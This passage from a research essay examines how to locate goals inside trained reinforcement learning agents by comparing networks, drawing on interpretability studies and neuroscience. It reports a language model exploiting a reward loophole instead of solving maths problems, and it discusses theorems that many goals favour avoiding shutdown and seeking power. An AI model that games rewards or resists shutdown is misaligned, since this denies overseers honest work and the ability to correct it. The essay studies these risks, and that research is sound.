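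The subtraction seems to have suppressed that skill without erasing it. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited model succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed all 20. If goals behave like these skills, a subtraction that stops an agent pursuing the key may leave intact most of what it learned about the key.

### Switching goals and transplanting weights

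In another forum project, a researcher trained a small agent to collect keys and repeatedly switched it between two rewards. Each 4×4 grid contained a blue key, a purple key, a key of some other colour and a moving ball. During a purple phase, the agent earned nearly 1 for the purple key, 0.1 for either of the others and −1 for hitting the ball. During a blue phase, the blue key was worth nearly 1 instead. The agent received no signal of which colour was currently valuable, so it could adapt only by changing its weights.

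Each phase lasted about 246,000 steps. At first the agent needed more than one phase to learn either task well, but later it usually reached an average reward of 0.9 to 0.95 by the end of each phase. This happened with all ten random seeds, although some runs temporarily got worse. The agent must have kept something useful between phases, probably including how to move, avoid the ball and pick up a key.

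The researcher suspected that the network had a separate, easily changed representation of its goal, but had not yet looked for one. Small changes spread over the whole network could also explain the fast switching. The saved networks would suit the subtraction strategy because they provide many blue and purple versions of one agent. Weights that change at every switch and change back at the next would be good candidates for representing the goal, provided they differ less between successive blue versions than between blue and purple ones. The network might also keep traces of the colour the agent is not currently pursuing.

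The post *Searching for Goals* went further and moved weights from one agent to another. Its agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps on Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict what it might be pursuing, but no better than probes on the raw observations. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found did not change what the agent pursued.

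The author then fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on narrower rewards, such as one only for killing cows. From each copy, the author transplanted only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original to earn as much of the new reward as the fine-tuned copy, averaged over 1,000 games. Transplants also worked for crafting torches and building bridges across water.

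The transplant may have involved only a few hundred weights because the fine-tuning heavily penalised changing them, rather than because the goal is represented compactly. Most of the new rewards were also for things that the agent already did in the ordinary game, so the transplant had to make the agent use an existing skill more often, without having to supply a new one. If the agent already gathers coal when it is near some, slightly strengthening that response could greatly increase the amount of coal it collects.

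The author similarly interprets the results as goal-specific reflexes. The agent seemed to have separate sets of weights tied to particular goals, with no sign of long-term planning towards any of them. If the network instead had one slot that could hold any goal, researchers could write a new goal into it, including one the agent had never trained on. Subtracting the weights of a cow-hunting copy from those of a torch-making copy could therefore reveal two reflexes but no general mechanism for choosing between goals.

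### Where training by reward changes the weights

Training on rewards also changes relatively few of a large language model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after such training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by reward training were spread across almost all layers rather than concentrated in one place. Retraining only those weights from the same starting point produced almost exactly the same model as training all of them.

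If the changed weights stored the goal, runs with different objectives should change different ones. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how many of one run's changed weights another run had also changed, in both directions:

| What differed between the runs | Observed overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% | 1.6 |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% | 1.8 |
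| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% | 2.6 |

The ratios are not strictly comparable, because sparser changes leave more room for overlap above chance and the last row used a different starting model. The runs in the first two rows also used pairs of better and worse replies instead of a numerical reward. Still, changing what the model learned from did not shift the updates to different weights, so the location of a change appears to reveal little about the objective.

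In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the location of weight changes to the starting model. Five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. The researchers measured the overlap between two runs as the number of weights changed in both divided by the number changed in either. In one set of weights, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. When they rotated parts of the starting model's weights without changing its outputs, the overlap fell to chance level.

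Much of the sparsity also comes from rounding. These models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. A weight of 0.5 therefore stays the same unless an update exceeds about 0.002. Training by reward typically uses small updates, and most of the sparsity disappears with larger updates or a more precise format. The measured sparsity also depends on how "unchanged" is defined. For the mathematics model DeepScaleR, Zhu and colleagues counted 53.8% of the weights as unchanged using a threshold that scales with each weight, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 77.4% using a fixed threshold.

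The direction of the weight changes might be more informative than their location. Wu and colleagues compared pairs of models trained on mathematics from the same starting point and found that their weight changes were nearly orthogonal in every layer. Orthogonal changes can still affect the same weights, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. Both models in each pair had learned to solve mathematics problems, so orthogonal changes in a key agent and a door agent would not show that their goals differ. Orthogonality also does not make the effects of two changes independent. The weight changes for different robot skills had an average cosine similarity of only 0.011, yet subtracting one skill often damaged others.

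In one case, the direction of the weight change did track a change in what a model was pursuing. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a language model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of the weight change stayed fairly stable in a run without cheating, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In a run where the model learned to cheat, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

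Deng and colleagues then restricted the updates to the main directions found in a short period of clean supervised training. After two passes through the data, the restricted model still solved just over half the problems honestly, while the unrestricted model, which was exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps, solved none honestly. Restricting the updates to the same number of random directions would show whether the clean directions matter or any narrow restriction would work as well.

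### Redirecting an agent by editing activations

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited activations instead of weights. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese agents, trained with the cheese in the upper right 5×5 region of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the upper right corner. A formula based on three distances in the maze predicted the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese, so the choice was not random.

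One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. The researchers looked through them and found 11 that appeared to track the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. It changed in 40% of the mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

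Mini and colleagues set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value and often saw the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured the effect as the typical probability of each correct move along the path to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the upper right corner.

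A control with randomly chosen channels makes the evidence look weaker. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 cheese-tracking channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Replacing 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's position differed, but almost half of their effect could come from disturbing any 11 channels.

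Reversing an edit did not reverse its effect here either. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the agent's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations made it much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the upper right corner attracted the agent to that corner when added but had no effect when subtracted.

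It is also unclear whether the 11 channels represent a goal or only the position of an object. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and editing a channel may make the network respond as if the cheese were elsewhere, while the agent still seeks cheese. The maze agent in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* is a closer example of changing which object an agent seeks. Its activations followed almost the same pattern for all four targets but differed in strength, and adding a constant to them redirected the agent to another target.

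### What a causal test must show

Before calling a residue a goal, researchers should show that changing it changes which outcome the agent pursues. For the key and door agents, they could transplant the candidate weights or activations from the door agent into the key agent and count how many runs end at the key, at the door and at neither. If the agent reached the key in 95% of runs before the transplant and reaches the door in 80% afterwards, the edit has changed which object it pursues. If most runs now end at neither, the edit may only have damaged the agent.

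The edit must therefore preserve the agent's competence. The edited agent should still avoid dead ends, take short routes, and reach the door about as efficiently as the agent trained to reach the door.

The test also has to use mazes that were not involved in finding the residue, with the walls, key and door in new places. A transplanted habit such as "turn left at the second junction" could take the agent to the door in familiar mazes but would fail when the door moves. The key and the door should lie in different directions so the researchers can tell a new target from a general preference for one side of the maze.

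Finally, the edit has to work better than a random edit that changes the same number of weights in the same layers by the same total amount. A stricter comparison would use the change from training another copy on the key again with a different seed, since changes from real training are more structured than random noise. Researchers should choose the strength of the edit on one set of mazes and report results on another, as Wang and colleagues did with their robot's starting positions.

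*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* offers a useful model for such tests. The researchers edited the Sokoban agent's plan along the directions their probes had found, which made the agent form and carry out a worse plan that they had chosen. They also built levels to test whether an edit could make the agent act optimally where it otherwise would not. Success in such a level is especially good evidence, because damaging a network rarely improves its behaviour.

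Agents that receive their goal as an input would provide a positive control, since researchers know where the goal enters the network and can change it exactly. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes goal encodings computed directly from the layout of a maze, which the researchers degraded with increasing noise. Replacing such an agent's encoding for "key" with the one for "door" would show how completely a perfect edit can redirect it. Editing whatever a goal-finding method identifies should have nearly the same effect. If a method fails this test, its failure to find a goal in an agent trained on a single reward would be very weak evidence that the agent doesn't represent one.

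## Differences that are not goals

Causal tests take time, and comparing two agents can produce hundreds of differences to test. Even a difference that exceeds the seed baseline and separates every key agent from every door agent may be unrelated to goals. It could come from what the agents saw in training, how the researcher wrote the reward, an effect of reward on perception, or an interaction between the reward and a particular maze.

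### Different rewards bring different experience

Once an agent has learned to reach the key, it spends most of its time on the way there. Suppose a side corridor near the key makes up 10% of what the key agent sees and 0.5% of what the door agent sees. Errors in that corridor count twenty times as much in the key agent's training, so the key agent may develop a detailed representation of the corridor and the door agent a crude one. The reward caused this difference only by changing the training data, and the corridor is neither agent's goal. Luck can have a similar effect, for instance if one agent explores a side room early on. The seed baseline should reveal differences due to luck, but not those due to the reward's effect on experience, because every key agent has them.

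Language models provide some evidence of how strongly narrow training data can mark a network. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the originals. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game of hiding a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).

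They then translated these averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary", although the web text had nothing to do with baking. With the difference added to its activations, the model answered a request for a joke with baking instructions. Another language model, given these results and allowed to put five prompts to the models, identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

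In most of these models, the difference revealed what the training texts were about, which is not the same as what the model pursues. A model trained on documents about cakes may have no goal involving cakes. The cat model is an exception, because its training data contained only numbers and the difference still pointed to cats, but it was the only model of its kind.

The researchers suspect overfitting. Since all the fine-tuning texts for a model shared a subject, a constant push towards that subject reduced the training error. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the corresponding part of the original model's activations. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning texts worse, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

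Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces. Adding 4,000 samples to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably. With 80,000 samples, adding the activation difference barely made a model's output more like the fine-tuning texts. In one model the traces fell to the baseline level with only 4,000 samples, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Broad training as a chatbot left little or no trace even without added ordinary text.

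All these models learned from fixed texts rather than by exploring an environment, but an agent with one reward gathers narrower data as it improves, so it could develop a similar offset. The risk seems greatest for a copy retrained on the door, because its most recent data come almost entirely from trips to the door. In the language models, the fine-tuning subject could still be identified even when the comparison also included the much larger change from a base model to a chatbot. A measure that subtracts each unit's mean would remove such a constant offset, while subtracting activations directly would keep it.

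Showing both agents the same pictures is therefore necessary, but not enough to isolate differences in their goals. It rules out differences between the pictures, but each agent's weights still reflect what it saw in training. The traces in the language models likewise appeared even when the text was identical.

A better control is to match the training data. A researcher could record 100,000 moves by an agent that wanders at random, label them once with the key reward and once with the door reward, and train a value-learning agent on each version, with the moves in the same order. Both agents would then have seen the same states. The reverse experiment would train two agents on the key reward, one from a key agent's recorded moves and one from a door agent's. This would measure the effect of experience alone, which stage-wise diffing can't measure.

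Agents trained on recordings can fail in situations the recordings rarely cover, so the researcher has to check their competence. Matching the states also does not remove one indirect effect of reward, because each agent's values still depend on its own policy through the transition matrix. Experience may not always matter much, since in Halvagal and colleagues' labyrinth the learning objective mattered more than how the agent gathered its data.

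### Shaping changes the values and keeps the goal

An agent that receives no reward until it reaches the key learns slowly, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way. This is called reward shaping, and careless shaping can change the best policy. If an agent receives a bonus for every step towards the key and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect the bonus forever by moving back and forth.

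Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this problem:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step takes the same amount away. If Φ is bounded and equals zero wherever a run ends, everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

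$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The value of every state s therefore changes by −Φ(s) under any policy. This change is the same for every action available in that state, so the best action stays the same.

If the key agent has γ at 0.9 and Φ is −0.1 times the number of moves to the key, then Φ is −0.4 four moves away. The shaping rewards on the way to the key are 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10. After discounting, they add up to exactly 0.4, which raises the value of the starting square from 0.73 to 1.13.

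| Moves to the key | Value without shaping | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1.39 |

With shaping, value is higher far from the key than next to it. An observer who took high values as a sign of the goal would conclude that this agent wants to get away from the key, when it walks straight there. Comparing it with an unshaped key agent would show a large difference in values caused by the reward, even though both agents have the same goal.

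The potential can even involve an object unrelated to the goal. If Φ depended on the distance to a lamp, an agent would need to represent the lamp's position to predict its rewards accurately, even though it had no reason to go to the lamp. The lamp would then appear in the residue.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change preserves the best policy in every environment, except positive linear transformations such as doubling every reward. More changes preserve the best policy if we know something about the environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve optimal policies.

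Watching the agents learn might not reveal the difference either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead starts with Φ added to its action values. For several learning algorithms, the two make the same updates throughout learning, and with many common ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. But their stored action values always differ by Φ(s).

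The remedy is to compare advantages instead of values. The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it is than following the policy:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both terms on the right, so the advantage stays the same. Four moves from the key, a step in the wrong direction has an advantage of −0.139 with or without shaping. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies the advantages by ten, so comparing agents also requires putting their advantages on a common scale.

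Hidden layers are harder to correct, because a network may mix Φ with other information before it computes any values. The researcher could train several key agents with different potentials to see how much a representation can vary while the goal stays the same. However, the theorem guarantees only that the agents have the same best policy. Shaping affects how an agent explores and how quickly it learns, so two networks that haven't reached that policy could have learned different goals. The researcher could test for this by moving the key in new mazes.

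### Reward can change the map itself

An agent's perception may also depend on its reward. The most detailed evidence comes from mice and rats, so it shows that such effects are possible, not that trained networks have them. Many cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation and memory, are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) recorded place cells in 11 mice running along a 450 cm virtual track. The mice could get sugar water by licking in a hidden 50 cm zone, which the researchers moved every few days. When the zone moved within the same track, about 21% of place cells kept firing at the same point on the track. Another 16% shifted their firing along with the reward, including cells that fired far from it. The rest gained or lost a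 firing location, shifted unpredictably or fitted no category.

If we treat the mouse before and after the reward moves as two agents, subtracting one's neural activity from the other's would flag every cell whose firing location shifted with the reward. But a cell that always fires a metre beyond the reward is still tracking the mouse's position, measured from the reward. It could help the mouse navigate without specifying what the mouse wants.

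Movement explains part of the shift too, because mice slow down as they approach the reward and speed up afterwards. Sosa and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate these influences. Among the reward-following cells that the model could describe well, position relative to the reward was the best predictor for 33%, running speed for 21% and position on the track for 18%.

The cells also did not divide neatly into a world model and a goal. Some track-based cells became reward-based on later days, and if a cell had two firing locations, the two usually moved independently. An artificial unit could likewise contribute to both kinds of representation, so sorting whole units into "shared" and "different" would be too crude.

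Reward can also affect the map far from where the animal receives it. Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022), in *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, studied mice that had stopped expecting a reward but remained engaged with their surroundings. Place cells were no longer concentrated around the reward, and their firing locations changed more throughout the environment. Comparing the two maps would show differences almost everywhere, even though the environment was the same.

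Grid cells, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that form a regular triangular pattern. In *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019) trained four rats to find food in three new places each day on a round board with 177 wells. Many of the grid cells' firing locations moved towards the food locations, and the distortion lasted. According to the supplementary materials, 56 of the 262 entorhinal cells recorded met the criteria for grid cells. The researchers compared unrewarded sessions before and after learning, and resampled the data to check that the effect didn't arise because the rats spent more time near the goals. *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps* also found that rats' entorhinal maps changed to include a learned reward location, which made it easier to decode the rat's position near that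 location.

A different task produced no such distortion. In *Cortical dissociation of spatial reference frames during place navigation* (LaChance, Gross and colleagues, 2025), rats had to enter an unmarked zone to release food at random places around the arena. The rats sought out the zone, but the firing locations of 81 grid cells did not cluster around it. Some cells in a neighbouring region at first appeared to be tuned differently near the zone, but this effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for the time the rats spent there.

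The two experiments differed in several ways, including that Boccara and colleagues moved the goals every day, while LaChance and colleagues kept theirs in one place. But one possible explanation is that grid patterns shift towards places where rats find food, rather than towards any place they are trying to reach. If so, the distortion would be a poor guide to an animal's goal when that goal is somewhere other than where it finds food.

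Some of what looks like goal coding may also come from the animal slowing down and waiting at the goal. O'Keefe and Krupic (2021), in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, reviewed experiments in which rats had to wait in a goal zone to earn food. Extra hippocampal firing appeared at the goal when the wait was two seconds but not when it was one. They note that this behaviour can't fully explain the firing, because in a task with a five-second wait at each of several goals, no cell fired at every goal.

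An artificial agent could plausibly develop similar distortions. In *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent whose artificial place cells fed directly into the parts that chose actions and estimated values. Errors in predicting reward also adjusted the place cells to improve the policy. They built the model to explain why place cells gather around rewards in rodents, but the same kind of error signal reaches the early layers of any network trained end to end. The key agent's map could therefore become finer around the key, even though the door agent's maze has the same layout.

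Matching the time agents spend in each place, as LaChance and colleagues did, removes one confound. To separate perceiving the key from pursuing it, a researcher could train a third agent that is rewarded for reaching the door and penalised for touching the key. This agent also needs to know where the key is. If the key agent differs in some way from the ordinary door agent but not from the key-avoiding agent, that difference probably reflects the key's relevance to the task rather than a goal of reaching it.

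Some differences may not affect later processing. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders* (Martín-Sánchez, Machens and Podlaski, 2025) shows mathematically that cells can fire differently in two environments while a fixed weighted sum of their activity gives the same position in both. The change lies entirely in directions that don't affect the sum. In an artificial network, a researcher can check for this by removing the difference and measuring whether the next layer changes.

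### When the parts are not separable

The logic of subtraction is much older than neural networks. In the 1860s, the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used it to time mental processes. Suppose someone takes 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, and 290 milliseconds when they must press the left button for red and the right for green. Donders would attribute the extra 90 milliseconds to recognising the colour and choosing a button.

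That conclusion requires what psychologists call pure insertion, the assumption that adding a new step leaves the old ones unchanged. That assumption could easily be false here. A person who doesn't know which button to press can't prepare the movement as fully, so the movement may take longer. The 90 milliseconds would then include this extra movement time as well as the time for the new steps.

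Brain-imaging researchers adopted the same method, subtracting activity during one task from activity during a slightly more demanding one. In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, Friston, Price and colleagues (1996) argued that pure insertion is not valid for the brain. They studied object naming, which involves recognising an object and retrieving the sound of its name. Recognising objects activated the inferotemporal cortex, in the lower temporal lobe. Retrieving names did not activate this region when there was no object to recognise, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects.

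Invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose the region's activity is 10 during a control task, 14 when a person recognises an object, 10 when they retrieve a name without recognising an object, and 18 when they do both. Subtracting recognition from naming gives 18 − 14 = 4, which suggests that the region retrieves names. But name retrieval without an object adds nothing. The extra activity is an interaction, the amount by which the effect of one component depends on another:

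$$(18 - 14) - (10 - 10) = 4$$

*Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies* (Price, Moore and Friston, 1997) points out that the difference between two tasks always includes this interaction. Only a factorial design, which tests every combination of the components, can measure it separately.

The subtraction strategy assumes pure insertion when it treats an agent as a fixed world model with a goal added. In a single maze, the difference between a key agent and a door agent combines the reward's general effect with its effects specific to that maze. A factorial design would cross two rewards with two mazes and train each of the four combinations from the same five sets of random initial weights, making 20 agents. The mazes would contain the same objects but have different walls.

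The researcher could then train probes on each agent and record how much of the variance in each quantity they explain. The averages might look like this, in per cent:

| Quantity | Key, maze 1 | Door, maze 1 | Key, maze 2 | Door, maze 2 | Average effect of reward | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's position | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor colour | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
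| Direction to the key | 85 | 35 | 85 | 35 | 50 | 0 |
| Whether a gate is open | 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 50 |

All the agents represent their own position. Their representation of floor colour depends on the maze and not the reward, perhaps because the colour marks slippery squares in maze 1. Based on maze 1 alone, the direction to the key and the state of the gate look like equally good candidates for the goal, since each differs by 50 points between key and door agents. In maze 2, only the representation of the direction to the key still depends on the reward. The gate mattered in maze 1 only because it was on the route to the key.

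The average effect of reward is still 25 points for the gate, so the average can be misleading, and the researcher should also require the difference to appear in each maze separately. In a similar approach, which Price and colleagues call conjunction analysis, a researcher compares several pairs of tasks and keeps only the difference that all the pairs share. With more agents, the researcher could compare the key agent with agents trained to reach a door, a lamp and a chair, and keep what distinguishes it from all three.

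The seed baseline is the variation among the five agents in each combination. If their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and are independent, the standard error is about 4.5 points for the average effect of reward and 8.9 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect would therefore take four times as many agents. If every combination uses the same starting weights, the researcher can also check whether the reward has the same effect from each starting point.

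Experiments on mice have come close to this design. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, moved a water reward between two places on one virtual track and switched other mice between two tracks. Of the cells that had a firing location under both reward positions, 4.2% followed the reward. When the track changed, ordinary place cells fired at new, apparently random locations, but a small group of cells kept firing near the reward. Sosa and colleagues similarly found that the share of place cells tied to the track fell from 21% to 8% when the track changed along with the reward location, while the share tied to the reward did not fall.

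Activity that follows the reward across environments is better evidence of a goal than a difference in one environment, but things other than goals also follow the reward. A mouse slows down near the water on every track, and a key agent may have a unit that becomes active near the end of any run. About a third of Gauthier and Tank's reward-following cells fired before both rewards, so drinking can't explain their activity, although expecting to drink still might.

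A researcher can add the other controls to the same design. Training each agent both with and without shaping, and both on its own experience and on a shared recording, would raise the number of agents from 20 to 80. That is feasible in a toy maze, but much less so for large language models, where researchers often have only one or two training runs to compare.

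## Goals that leave no difference

Controls like these remove false candidates for the goal, but they don't help with a goal that never becomes a candidate, either because both agents have it or because the comparison can't detect how they differ.

### Subgoals that both agents share

Suppose the maze also contains a pit that ends the run without a reward. The key agent and the door agent both learn to walk around it, and both networks may contain a feature that activates near the pit and turns the agent away. Because the agents share this feature, the subtraction strategy assigns it to their world model, even though it helps determine which outcomes they steer towards.

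The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some subgoals, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that very different agents are likely to pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. These subgoals may matter more for safety than the final goals, because an agent that resists shutdown is hard to correct whatever its final goal is.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of this idea into theorems by counting how many reward functions favour each choice. Suppose an agent can go left to a shutdown square, which it can never leave, or right to a room with three squares, in any of which it can stay. If the four squares have different rewards, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will settle on the best one. Of the 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the squares, six put the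 highest on the shutdown square, and the other 18 lead the agent to go right.

They define the power of a state as the average, over many possible rewards, of the best value the agent could achieve from there:

$$\mathrm{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

V* is the value of the best policy. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average value of such a number. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

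The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward. A related result holds for any discount factor, but it requires one branch to contain an exact copy of the other branch's options. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli later considered other kinds of decision-maker, including ones that learn from their environment.

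Training does not pick rewards at random, however. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only goals under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. It assumes that the agent learns one of these goals at random and then enters a new situation, from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so the same counting argument applies. If n of the states the agent can reach are worth revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

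In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, so a state counts towards n if the discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, that includes any square up to 22 moves away where the agent can stay. They list their assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that no reward is negative, as simplifications to relax in future work.

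Critics doubt that such counts predict what an agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same argument most rewards should favour entering it. Either agents would go there, which gives designers an easy way to contain them, or they would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, which makes counting states a poor guide to behaviour.

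The paper also objects to the shuffling of rewards. Someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her would rob her if the two values were swapped, but this doesn't mean that the person could easily have had the swapped values. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose argument *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, holds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards particular choices but don't guarantee them.

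In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends the weaker claim that power is a convergent subgoal, but that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first option, because it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the second, because it gets that outcome with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney concludes that convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any final goal.

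These objections matter a great deal for forecasts about advanced AI, but much less for the subtraction strategy. Subtraction removes a subgoal if the two agents being compared share it, even if most possible agents don't. Two agents can easily share a subgoal. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, death ends the game, so a player who wants to eat dots and one who wants to visit a certain corner both have to avoid the ghosts.

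The best remedy is to add an agent that doesn't need the subgoal. A third agent could learn to reach the key in a maze where stepping into the pit only returns it to the previous square. Any feature that the first two agents share and the third lacks may represent pit avoidance. Researchers could also strengthen features shared by the first two agents and see whether both start to walk around an empty square. Both tests require researchers to guess the subgoal in advance, which is easy for a pit but much harder for a subgoal that nobody expected.

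### Different rewards, the same learned goal

In CoinRun's usual training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level are the same. Training one agent on each reward, with the same starting weights, levels and random choices, would produce two identical networks. Subtracting one from the other would leave exactly zero, even though both agents would have learned to run right.

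Rewards can even have very different values and still produce similar behaviour. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise, which works because the agent hides the block by covering it. In a grid with two goal blocks, one always remained visible, so the network output about 0 when the agent reached a block and slightly less than 0 elsewhere. Agents trained on these outputs earned almost as much true reward as agents trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a block scored higher than any other step. Michaud and colleagues point out that the two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks,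 since the network would output 1 when the agent used it.

A reward can also add little to a goal that the agent already has. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), agents learned to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. They received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes, then retrained a copy of each agent on each of eight second objects, making 108 agents in total. They later added 190 agents, many of which also saw an unrewarded object during training.

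To measure preferences, the researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with a new colour or shape, with 100 runs per pair. They then used the results to give each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of pairs left out of the calculation. The agents thus had fairly consistent preferences, even though none of the initial 108 agents had to choose between two objects in training.

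Averaging the scores over all objects with a given feature showed what each agent had learned to value. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses. An exception was an agent trained on a red diamond, which mainly pursued red objects. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds.

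When the two training objects shared a feature, retraining strengthened the preference for that feature and inhibited the preference for the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A version that treats all features equally is

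$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{c - \phi\cdot w}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

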